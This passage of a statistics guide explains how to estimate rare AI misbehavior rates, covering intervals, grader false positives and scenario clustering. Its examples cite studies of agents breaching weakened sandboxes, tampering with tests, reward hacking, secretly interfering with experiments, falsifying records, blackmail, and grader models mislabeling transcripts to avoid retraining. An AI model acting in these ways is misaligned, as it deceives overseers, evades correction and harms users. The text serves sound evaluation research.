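Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and Agresti-Coull, for its simplicity, beyond that. They call Clopper-Pearson wastefully conservative. This advice suits ordinary proportions better than rare misbehavior. Agresti-Coull gives a negative lower limit for one occurrence in 1,000 runs. Wilson's coverage drops to about 84% when the true rate is near 0.18/n, which is about 1 in 5,700 for 1,000 runs. A laboratory that sees one occurrence at that rate will compute a Wilson lower limit just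 above the true rate and wrongly exclude it. Brown and colleagues propose a modification based on the Poisson distribution, which lowers the limit for a single occurrence to 0.051/n.

Clopper-Pearson is the safer default when there are only a handful of occurrences. It guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, and for 3 in 1,000 it is only slightly wider than the alternatives. Once there are a few dozen occurrences, the choice of interval hardly matters.

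Bowyer and colleagues argue against using normal approximations for language-model evaluations. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval, which uses the normal approximation, contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior performed well. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so rare behavior is a harder test of these intervals.

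Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but decline to name a safe cutoff. For rare behavior, even thousands of runs may not be enough, because a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs would appear only about three times in 3,000.

### Reporting zero occurrences

A researcher who sees nothing in 1,000 runs should report the count and an upper limit, as in "0 of 1,000 runs, 95% upper limit 0.30%". Readers may take "0%" to mean that the behavior is absent. The 0.30% comes from the rule of three. The Clopper-Pearson limit in the table is 0.37% because a two-sided interval reserves half of its 5% error for a lower limit, which is useless when the count is zero. Either figure is fine if the researcher states whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

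Zero counts cause a different problem when researchers want to divide one rate by another. Williams and colleagues faced this when they compared predicted with observed rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT, and they replaced every rate K/N with

(K + ½)/(N + 1),

which is the average of the Jeffreys posterior. Zero in 1,000 becomes 0.05%, or 1 in 2,002, and the ratio stays finite.

The smoothed value of a zero count depends only on the number of runs. If the behavior appears in none of 1,000 laboratory runs and none of 100,000 field runs, smoothing makes the laboratory rate look 100 times higher. Williams and colleagues used smoothed rates only for description, and scored the forecasts in their preregistered tests against the raw counts. Anyone who reports smoothed rates should print the raw counts beside them.

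### Comparing two small rates

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reported on Anthropic's tests of whether models use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, but these figures alone are not enough to rank the two models.

The usual planning target is 80% power: an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of runs per model is about

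n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For 3.1% and 3.3% this comes to about 120,000 independent runs of each model. With 1,000 runs each, the power is 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when two models are identical. Unless the evaluation used close to 120,000 runs per model, its results can't distinguish the two models. The older Mythos 5 scored 39% on the same evaluation, and about 20 runs per model would be enough to distinguish it from Mythos 5.2.

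Running both models on the same scenarios can reduce the required sample size, because some scenarios make every model more likely to misbehave. The reduction is larger when the risk is concentrated in fewer scenarios. If each model misbehaves about 20% of the time in the same few scenarios and never elsewhere, running each model once per scenario and analyzing the results in pairs cuts the required sample size by about a fifth, to just under 100,000. If the risk is spread evenly across scenarios, there is almost no reduction.

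When both rates are small and one is R times the other, the formula simplifies to

n ≈ 7.85(1 + R) / ((R − 1)² p),

where p is the lower rate. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs per model, and telling 0.1% from 1% takes about 1,100. Dividing both rates by ten multiplies the runs by ten.

Comparing many models raises the requirement again, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant. The correction must also count comparisons that researchers made but did not report.

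#### Ratios and differences

Increases from 0.1% to 0.3% and from 3.1% to 3.3% are both 0.2 percentage points, but the first triples the rate. Differences between low rates nearly always look negligible, which is one reason to report the ratio.

Ratios also carry over from the laboratory to the field more easily than differences do. If two models tamper with tests in 20% and 10% of impossible tasks, and impossible tasks make up 0.5% of real use, the difference shrinks from 10 points in the laboratory to 0.05 points in the field, but the ratio is still two to one. This holds if both models encounter impossible tasks equally often and behave on them as they did in the laboratory.

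The difference is still the right figure for counting harm. At a million runs a month, both of the rises above add 2,000 incidents.

A ratio of two rates also needs an interval, and there is a simple exact one when both models have the same number of runs. If model B misbehaves R times as often as model A and both rates are small, each occurrence comes from B with probability R/(1 + R). Suppose A misbehaves in 3 of 1,000 runs and B in 9 of 1,000. B accounts for 9 of the 12 occurrences, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for that share is 43% to 95%. Converting back gives a ratio between 0.75 and 17, so the threefold difference in the data is compatible with equal rates.

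Bowyer and colleagues prefer to draw samples from the two Bayesian posteriors, which also gives the probability that one model's rate exceeds the other's. Here that probability is about 95% with uniform priors. It seems more decisive than the exact interval, but it doesn't measure how much worse B is.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Each of these intervals is calculated as if the count of occurrences were correct. But a grader can miss real cases or flag clean runs, and when the behavior is rare, false flags distort the estimated rate more than missed cases do.

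Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and the grader catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 999 of the 99,900 clean runs. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or 8%, are real, and the reported rate of 1.09% is about eleven times the true rate.

In symbols, if θ is the true rate, r the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of runs that the grader flags is

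p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

The two errors cancel when θ = f/(1 − r + f), which is 9% for this grader. The grader overstates rates below 9% and understates rates above it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arithmetic at Pinterest, where a language model labels daily samples of posts. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. False flags can inflate the measured rate by any factor if the true rate is low enough, whereas missed cases reduce it by at most the share missed.

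False-positive rates well above 1% are common. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, a 2026 study of whether medical models reveal diagnoses, had a person blindly label 300 outputs that a model had already graded. The grader had missed nothing, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because it had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 7% (19 of 268 actual negatives). If a behavior occurred in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, 1.4% of such a grader's flags would be correct.

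#### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

With the numbers above, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction to model graders. Researchers estimate r and f on a calibration set, a batch of runs that people have also labeled, and then use them to correct the flag rate on the full set.

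The corrected rate is very sensitive to small errors in f, the false-positive rate. If the calibration set puts f at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.21%. If it puts f at 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists this as a known failure of the method whenever flags are rarer than the assumed false-positive rate.

An approximate variance, which both Lee and colleagues and Dobi and colleagues use, shows how much checking this demands:

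Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(p̂) + θ²Var(r̂) + (1 − θ)²Var(f̂)] / (r − f)².

When θ is 0.001, the factor θ² makes uncertainty about sensitivity nearly irrelevant, but uncertainty about f is not reduced. Even with unlimited graded runs, people would have to check about 140,000 clean runs to reduce the standard error of θ to 0.03 percentage points, about a third of the rate. They could get the same precision without the grader by reading about 11,000 randomly chosen runs.

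Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for a corrected grader to beat human labels alone. For a 1-in-1,000 behavior and a grader with 90% sensitivity, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.07%, which is lower than the behavior's own rate. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition there, even though the outcomes are much more common, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. In simulations, their confidence intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, but the lowest nonzero rate they simulated was 5%.

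The calibration set needs to be large even if the grader makes no errors on it. If the grader flags none of m clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/m on its false-flag rate f. Showing that false flags are no more common than a 1-in-1,000 behavior therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. Dobi and colleagues start correcting for false flags once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and showing that f is below that level for the same behavior takes about 30,000 clean runs.

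Calibration sets in practice are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI peer reviews, corrected for the errors of a grader that judged whether two review comments made the same point. The grader was wrong on three of the 94 negative pairs. The study carried the uncertainty about the error rates into the final interval by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the error rates, which is good practice. But with so few pairs, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%, a range that may be acceptable for a common outcome but is far too wide for a rare one.

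#### Other corrections

Other methods also combine a model grader's flags with human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that Rogan-Gladen becomes unstable when r − f is small, and considers PPI++, which starts from the human-labeled rate and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the grader's flag rates on the full set and on the calibration set. It chooses the multiple to reduce variance, so a poor grader gets little weight. But with the 90%-and-1% grader and a 1-in-1,000 behavior, even the best multiple gives a variance only about 7% lower than that from human labels alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) fits the failure rate by maximum likelihood, with constraints on how bad the grader can be.

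PPI-type methods also need a calibration set with the same mix of real and clean cases as the full set, but a random sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about one real case. With Rogan-Gladen, researchers can add known misbehavior to the calibration set, because the method only needs the grader's error rates to be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues show that a difference in the mix biases PPI's basic form but not Rogan-Gladen.

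A grader's false-positive rate measured on ordinary coding sessions will be too low for a scenario full of near misses, such as an agent that considers using a stolen password and then declines. The clean runs in the calibration set should therefore come from the scenario under study.

### Reading every flagged run

The grader in the example flagged 1,089 of 100,000 runs. A person could read all of them in a few weeks if each took ten minutes. They would keep the 90 real cases and discard the rest, so the false-positive rate would no longer affect the estimate. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 100 cases, or a rate of 0.1%, with a relative error of about 11%. This is far more precise than the correction and takes less than a hundredth of the reading.

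When a behavior is rare, researchers should normally read the flagged runs. The researchers in the medical study did this for the type of verdict that had caused most of the errors, and changed 890 of 1,084 positive labels on model outputs to negative. If there are too many flagged runs to read, researchers can read a random sample to estimate the share that are real.

Reading the flagged runs doesn't reveal the cases the grader missed. In the example, ten real cases are among the 98,911 unflagged runs. If people read 3,000 of those at random and find nothing, the rule of three still allows for missed cases in up to 0.1% of unflagged runs, so the true rate could be twice the rate estimated from the flags. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), on AI agents whose posts disclose details about their owners, treats 1.7% of unflagged posts as missed disclosures and calls misses rare. If the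 rate estimated from the flags were 1 in 1,000, the same percentage would mean that the grader had missed nearly all the cases.

Weighted sampling can find missed cases with fewer labels. Dobi and colleagues give each post a rough risk score, sample high-scoring posts more often, and then weight each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. At a fixed labeling budget, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In their simulations, a moderate preference for risky posts narrowed the interval by 46%, but an extreme preference widened it because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. Researchers could sample unflagged runs in the same way, using a second grader's suspicion score.

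Missed cases also make a zero count weaker evidence of a low rate. If the grader catches a fraction r of real cases, ruling out a rate θ takes about 3/(rθ) unflagged runs instead of 3/θ. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this reasoning to plan an audit. They assumed that human readers would catch 80% of cases and an automated grader half, so ruling out a flaw in 5% of transcripts would take about 75 transcripts with human readers or 120 with the automated grader. Ruling out a 0.1% rate with the automated grader would take about 6,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader of customer-service agents that recognized only about a fifth of the known types of defect. The grader reported no defects in one deployment, and the study concludes that this result is uninformative about the true rate.

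#### Human readers are graders too

Reviewers disagree about borderline cases, so a change of reviewer can look like a change in the model. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recorded job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the agent's raw scores stopped improving, but its adjusted scores kept rising.

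Some apparent grader errors come from the reference labels. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), reviewers checked 25 answers that avoided the planted error but that a model grader had still flagged. None of the flags was clearly a false alarm, and in 22 cases the grader had found a different, real error. Before measuring a grader's accuracy, researchers need a written definition of the behavior and, ideally, two readers who apply it independently.

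Using the same grader for laboratory and field runs, as Williams and colleagues did, removes one source of inconsistency. If the grader's sensitivity is the same in both places, it cancels out of the ratio, but false positives don't. If the true rate is 1% in the laboratory and 0.1% in the field, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.89% of laboratory runs and 1.09% of field runs, so a tenfold difference looks less than twofold.

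### What to report

A reader should be able to recompute the rate and judge how far to trust it. That takes the following:

- The number of occurrences and the number of runs, as whole numbers. "0.3%" could mean 3 in 1,000 or 300 in 100,000, and the second estimate is ten times as precise.
- The number of scenario variants and how the runs were divided among them, since 1,000 runs of one variant say less about a type of situation than 50 runs of each of 20 (and the interval has to allow for that clustering).
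- The interval method and the confidence level, and whether the limit is one-sided.
- The grader's definition of the behavior, its sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the counts of labeled runs behind both figures. If people read the flagged runs, the report should give the number of flags and how many were real.
- The stopping rule. Three occurrences in a planned 1,000 runs give an estimate of 0.3%, but if the third one ended the experiment at run 1,000, Haldane's estimate is 0.2%.
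- Every attempt, including scenarios that never produced the behavior, prompts that the researchers abandoned, and runs that crashed.

Researchers are most likely to leave out the failed attempts, and this can make an otherwise careful estimate much too high. Suppose a laboratory builds 20 scenarios, runs each 100 times, and the true rate is 1% in all of them. There is an 81% chance that at least one scenario shows the behavior three or more times. If the laboratory reports only its best scenario, it will usually claim a rate at least three times too high, and no choice of interval can correct that. Reporting all 2,000 runs would typically give about 20 occurrences, a rate close to 1%.

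## How many scenario variants are needed before a rate generalizes

A researcher who runs one scenario 10,000 times can estimate its elicitation probability precisely and still know almost nothing about a slightly different scenario. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often an agent tampers with tests when its task is impossible, and can write as many variants of that situation as it likes. In 10% of the variants, some detail of the setup, such as a tight deadline, gives the agent a 1% chance of tampering in each run, and in the rest the chance is zero. The average rate over all variants is 10% × 1% = 0.1%.

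If the laboratory picks one variant at random and runs it 10,000 times, it has a 90% chance of seeing no tampering, and the rule of three will then put the rate below 0.03%. Otherwise it will see about 100 cases and report a rate of 1%. Both results exclude the true average of 0.1% at 95% confidence. Each is correct for the variant tested but wrong for impossible tasks in general.

### Two sources of error

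Let B be the variance of the elicitation probability from one variant to another. Let W be the average variance of a single run within a variant, which is p(1 − p) for a variant with probability p. If the laboratory draws k variants at random and runs each of them m times, the variance of its average rate is

B/k + W/(km).

More runs per variant shrink only the second term. In the example,

B = 10% × 0.01² − 0.001² = 0.000009,

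W = 10% × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099.

With ten variants and 1,000 runs of each, the first term is 0.0000009 and the second is about 0.0000001. The standard error is the square root of their sum, or 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the rate. A million runs of each variant would reduce the standard error only to 0.095 points.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between variants:

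ρ = B/(B + W) = 0.000009/0.000999 ≈ 0.009.

The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the average, compared with the same number of independent runs:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 999 × 0.009 ≈ 10.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. The 10,000 runs estimate the rate about as precisely as 1,000 independent runs, each using a freshly drawn variant. Running the same ten variants more times can never raise the effective sample size above k/ρ, which is about 1,110.

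A correlation of 0.009 looks negligible, and with ten runs per variant it would be. For a yes-or-no outcome there is a more telling way to write it:

ρ = (q − r)/(1 − r),

where r is the overall rate and q is the chance that a second run of the same variant shows the behavior, given that the first one did. Here r is 0.1% and q is 1%. When a behavior is rare, ρ is always close to q or a little below it. In the earlier example of a 20% risk in one scenario of 200, q is 20% and ρ is about 0.2, so ten variants with 1,000 runs each would be worth only 50 independent runs.

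The table compares ways of spending about 10,000 runs on the deadline example.

| Variants × runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | Chance of seeing no tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10,000 | 91 | 110 | 0.30 | 90% |
| 10 × 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 35% |
| 30 × 333 | 4.0 | 2,500 | 0.063 | 5% |
| 100 × 100 | 1.9 | 5,300 | 0.043 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 1.1 | 9,250 | 0.033 | under 0.01% |

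Nearly all of the 35% comes from samples that include no variant with a deadline. The chance of this with ten random variants is 0.9¹⁰ = 35%, and more runs of the same variants can't make up for it. With 30 variants, the chance falls to 4%. The remaining fraction of a percentage point comes from risky variants that show no misbehavior in 333 runs.

For a single scenario, the relative error of a measured rate is about one over the square root of the number of occurrences. Once there are many variants, the number of different variants behind those occurrences matters as well. If a share s of variants carries the risk, and all of them carry the same risk, then differences between variants alone produce a relative error of

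√((1 − s)/(sk)),

which is close to one over the square root of the number of risky variants in the sample. In the example, a relative error of 30% takes at least 100 variants, of which about ten will be risky, and a relative error of 10% takes at least 900. A hundred occurrences that all come from one variant say less about the general rate than ten occurrences from ten variants.

### Dividing a budget between variants and runs

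Writing a new variant costs more than rerunning an old one, so one run per variant is rarely the best plan. Suppose each variant costs v to build and each run costs c. The total cost is k(v + mc). Multiplying this by the variance gives

(B + W/m)(v + mc) = Bv + Wc + Bcm + Wv/m,

from which k has dropped out. The expression is smallest where the last two terms are equal, at

m = √((v/c) × W/B) = √((v/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

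In the deadline example, W/B is 110. If an agent run costs $200 and a variant takes $2,000 of engineering time to build, v/c is 10 and the best plan is about 33 runs per variant. If a variant costs as much as 1,000 runs, the best plan is 332 runs per variant, almost exactly the plan with 30 variants and 333 runs each. A thousand runs per variant would be optimal only if a variant cost as much as 9,000 runs.

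Doubling or halving m from its optimum raises the cost of a given precision by only about a tenth. A wrong guess at ρ can matter more. At the same prices but with a ρ of 0.2, the optimum is about six runs per variant, and a laboratory that planned for a ρ of 0.009 would spend about 80% more than necessary. A small pilot study seldom helps, because a rare behavior usually won't appear in it. The practical course is to start with many variants and few runs of each. If the behavior appears, the laboratory can rerun the variants that showed it. The rate in the new runs, not counting the runs that prompted them, is a direct estimate of q and hence of ρ.

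### When every variant comes up clean

Suppose all ten variants finish their 1,000 runs each without any tampering. Applying the rule of three to the 10,000 runs gives an upper limit of 0.03%, which is less than a third of the true rate. This will happen in more than a third of such experiments.

The rule works if the laboratory counts variants instead. If none of k independent variants shows the behavior, the laboratory can be 95% confident that at most about 3/k of all variants would show it under the same test. The exact limit is 26% for ten variants, 9.5% for 30, and 1% for 300. The share of risky variants could be slightly higher, because a risky variant can go through the test without showing the behavior. A variant with a 1% risk per run has a 96% chance of showing the behavior at least once in 333 runs, so if none of 30 variants shows it, the limit on the share with at least that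 risk is 9.8%.

A limit on the share of risky variants gives a tighter limit on the average rate only if we also assume a maximum risk per variant. If at most 26% of variants carry any risk, and none carries more than a 1% risk, the average rate is at most about 0.26%. Without such an assumption, ten clean variants are compatible with a quarter of all variants producing the behavior every time, so the limit on the average rate is also 26%, the same as ten single runs would give.

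The number of variants to build depends on how rare the risky variants can be before the laboratory accepts missing them. A 95% chance of including at least one risky variant requires 29 variants if one in ten is risky and 598 if one in 200 is. If one in 200 is risky and misbehaves in 20% of runs, a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once requires about 890 variants at five runs each.

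### Test materials as a sample

Psychologists ran into this problem half a century ago. Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) concerned experiments that compare kinds of words. An experimenter might time 50 people as they recognize 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual significance test treated the people as a sample from a larger population but treated the words as if they were the only ones in the language, so a few odd nouns could pass for a fact about nouns. Clark's remedy was to compute the test statistic once across people (F₁) and once across words (F₂), and to combine them as

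min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂).

The result is smaller than either statistic. Values of 8 and 5, each significant on its own in an experiment of this size, combine to 3.1, which is not significant. Several published findings lost their significance when Clark reanalyzed them this way.

Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd showed in 2014 that if an experiment has a fixed number of stimuli, adding participants raises its statistical power only up to a ceiling, which can lie well below 100%. In the deadline example, ten variants likewise give at most a 65% chance of seeing any tampering, even with unlimited runs.

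Tal Yarkoni's *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) extended the argument to everything an experiment holds constant, including the task, the instructions and the laboratory. One example was a replication project on verbal overshadowing, the finding that people who describe a face are worse at recognizing it afterwards. Many laboratories tested a very large number of participants, but they all used the same video of a robbery, so adding participants could not show whether the effect holds for other faces. Yarkoni calculated that moderate variation between videos would make the average effect indistinguishable from zero.

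In *There Is No Generalizability Crisis*, a commentary replying to Yarkoni, Daniël Lakens and colleagues argue that scientists learn how widely a claim holds by testing theories, and don't need to sample from a population of possible experiments. A more practical objection, nearly as old as Clark's paper, is that experimenters choose their materials by hand, so a formula that assumes random sampling gives a false sense of rigor.

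Whether these objections hold depends on the claim. A laboratory can show with one well-made scenario that a model can blackmail someone, or that a deadline makes tampering more likely in some task. But a rate is an average over a population of situations, and it has no meaning until someone specifies that population. The complaint about hand-picked materials is also correct, but it is a reason to trust a clustered interval less and doesn't justify the narrower interval that ignores variants.

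If the claim is about language models in general, the models become another sample, and three models from one developer are a small one.

### Clustered errors in model evaluations

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models. It treats a benchmark's questions as draws from a larger unseen population, and splits the variance of a score into a part between questions and a part within them. In one example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance within questions is twice the variance between them and ρ is one third. Asking every question twice removes a third of the total variance, asking four times removes half, and no amount of repetition removes more than two thirds.

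On ordinary benchmarks, repeats add little after the first few. In the deadline example, the variance within variants is 110 times the variance between them, so repeats remain useful up to about a hundred per variant.

When items come in related groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. Apart from a negligible correction, one computes it by adding up each cluster's differences from the overall average, squaring these totals, summing the squares, taking the square root, and dividing by the number of results. Suppose each of ten variants is a cluster of 1,000 runs, and one variant has ten cases of tampering while the others have none. The overall average is 0.001. The differences add up to 10 − 1 = 9 in the variant with tampering and to −1 in each of the others. The squares sum to 81 + 9 = 90, so the standard error is √90/10,000, or 0.095%. Treating all 10,000 runs as independent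 would give 0.032%, a third as much.

Gaps of this size occur in real benchmarks. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about nine, so the questions provided roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, which has three or four questions per passage. Miller concludes that Llama 3's developers probably published confidence intervals that were too narrow for reading tests, and advises evaluators to report the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

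The clustered standard error relies on a normal approximation across clusters, which fails when there are few clusters and most have no occurrences. For the ten variants above, it gives an interval of 0.1% ± 0.19%, whose lower limit is negative. Dividing both the occurrences and the runs by the design effect roughly corrects this. Ten in 10,000 becomes about one in 1,000, for which the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.003% to 0.56%.

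The evalci library by Chandrahas automates part of this with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, treating repeated answers to one question as a cluster. For the same ten variants, it would repeatedly draw ten at random with replacement. About 35% of those draws leave out the only variant with tampering, and the resulting interval runs from 0% to 0.3%. If no variant had shown tampering, the interval would be 0% to 0%. A bootstrap cannot account for kinds of variant missing from the data, so a result with no tampering still needs the 3/k limit. The library's planning function can account for questions that are hard for both of two models, but not for the correlation between runs of a single variant, so users have to apply the design effect themselves.

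### How far rates differ between scenarios

This matters because models misbehave much more often on some tasks than on others. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks and about 30% on another. If the suites are weighted equally, that gap implies a correlation ρ of about 0.17 between runs of the same task, before counting any differences between tasks within a suite. At that value, ten runs per task have a design effect of 2.5.

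In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran many models on the same few scenarios, 20 times each. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that the team has decided to run, and may block or alter it without permission. In another, the founder of a failing startup asks the agent to tidy up financial records that show a suspicious payment.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with the records |
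|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The order of the models nearly reverses between the two columns. Some reversal is expected, because one column measures misconduct against the user's wishes and the other measures misconduct in line with them. But a reader who judged the models' general tendency to misbehave from only one column would be wrong about most of them.

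Lynch and colleagues explain that their error bars show how much a rate might change if they drew another 20 runs of the same scenario. Ten of the models never secretly interfered with the experiment in a combined 200 runs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on their average rate in this scenario, but the 200 runs count as only one scenario when used as evidence about secret sabotage in general.

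Averaging over more scenarios gives a more reliable rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, scores 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

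Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on this test, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about the width that 140 independent runs would give. If the 8.0% that Gray Swan reports for Gemini 4 Neon is similarly uncertain, the difference between the two models could be due to chance, but the 62.8% that Faisal quotes for Gemini 3.8 Flash is too high for chance to explain. The averages also don't show how concentrated the cheating is. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean a 20% risk in one scenario and none in the other 24, or a 0.8% risk in all 25. Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, so readers can check how much the rates vary.

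A model that did not cheat in any of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of scenarios of the same kind. If scenarios in the same environment tend to have the same outcome, the effective number of independent scenarios is closer to 11 than to 25, and the upper limit rises to 24%.

Anthropic used a smaller design to measure biased reasoning, in which a model talks itself into ignoring a rule or evidence that its target is real. It wrote 12 scenarios and ran each five times, for 60 runs of every model version, and a grader scored each run from 1 to 10. The design effect is 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores from the same scenario. The 60 runs are equivalent to 60 independent runs if ρ is zero, 20 if it is 0.5, and 12 if runs of the same scenario always get the same score. Five runs per scenario is the most efficient choice when ρ is a third and a scenario takes about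 12 times the resources of a run, so this split is sensible for a common behavior.

It works much less well for rare behavior. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both had a median score of 1, the best possible, but each also had a few high scores. Five high scores from one scenario would suggest a specific weakness that a set of 12 scenarios could easily have missed, while five from different scenarios would suggest a low risk across many scenarios.

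Anthropic applied the same logic elsewhere in its investigation when it asked Mythos 5, at various points in a transcript, whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm slightly less often right after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic noted that collecting more answers at the same points would add very little precision, because answers that follow the same action are highly correlated.

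### What makes variants independent

The formulas count variants and assume that each is an independent draw. Two variants are independent if, once the average rate is known, knowing the rate in one doesn't help predict the rate in the other. Fifty files with different names can contain far fewer than fifty independent variants.

The easiest way to get many variants is to write one scenario and ask a language model for 30 paraphrases. The paraphrases will differ in names, wording and perhaps industry, but they keep the original plot, including whatever detail makes it risky or safe. Suppose the risk in the deadline example depends on the plot. Thirty paraphrases of one plot then miss the behavior 90% of the time, the same as a single variant. Ten paraphrases each of three plots miss it 73% of the time, and thirty separate plots miss it 5% of the time. Rewording can change an elicitation probability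 considerably, so paraphrases are still useful for measuring sensitivity to wording.

The mathematics test MGSM contains 250 questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that the clustered standard error on this test was 1.88 times the naive one, which corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. The 2,500 items therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Paraphrases within one language probably resemble one another more closely than translations do.

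When variants come in families, the variance has three parts:

F/f + V/(fg) + W/(fgm),

where F is the variance between families, V the variance between variants of the same family, f the number of families, g the number of variants in each, and m the number of runs of each variant. Only more families can shrink the first part. A laboratory that uses paraphrases should treat each seed as one cluster, whatever the number of files.

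Seeds also overlap, less obviously, when one model writes them all. A model asked for 30 unrelated stories about an agent under pressure will reuse similar settings, characters and kinds of dilemma. A single human author does this too, though to a lesser extent. Using several authors, several generating models, or outside source material such as real bug reports reduces the overlap.

Building scenarios from a grid of features can produce many combinations while testing only a few settings of each feature. With four features (say, the industry, the obstacle, the pressure on the agent and the amount of supervision) and three settings for each, a laboratory can produce 81 combinations, but these include only three kinds of obstacle. If one kind of obstacle in ten causes the misbehavior and the three are chosen at random, all 81 combinations will miss it 73% of the time. The grid is still a good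 way to find out which of its features matter.

Sometimes the shared element lies outside the text. Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models that grade transcripts will give a false label when they dislike what the label will be used for. For each model and condition, they collected 90 judgments from 18 transcripts, an average of five per transcript, and computed error bars by bootstrapping over the 90 judgments. If ρ within transcripts were 0.3, intervals that account for the clustering would be about one and a half times as wide. Their main result would still clearly hold, since Claude Mythos Preview mislabeled 85.6% of cases when a truthful label would have trained away the behavior and 16.7% when the consequence was reversed. The narrow set of transcripts limits generality more, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced the refusals in all 18, on just two themes, and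 collecting more judgments of them cannot correct for that.

#### Runs that influence one another

Laboratories often run agents in parallel, and agents that share a folder, cache or message board can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the effect of this in 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, although such agents rarely cheated when alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

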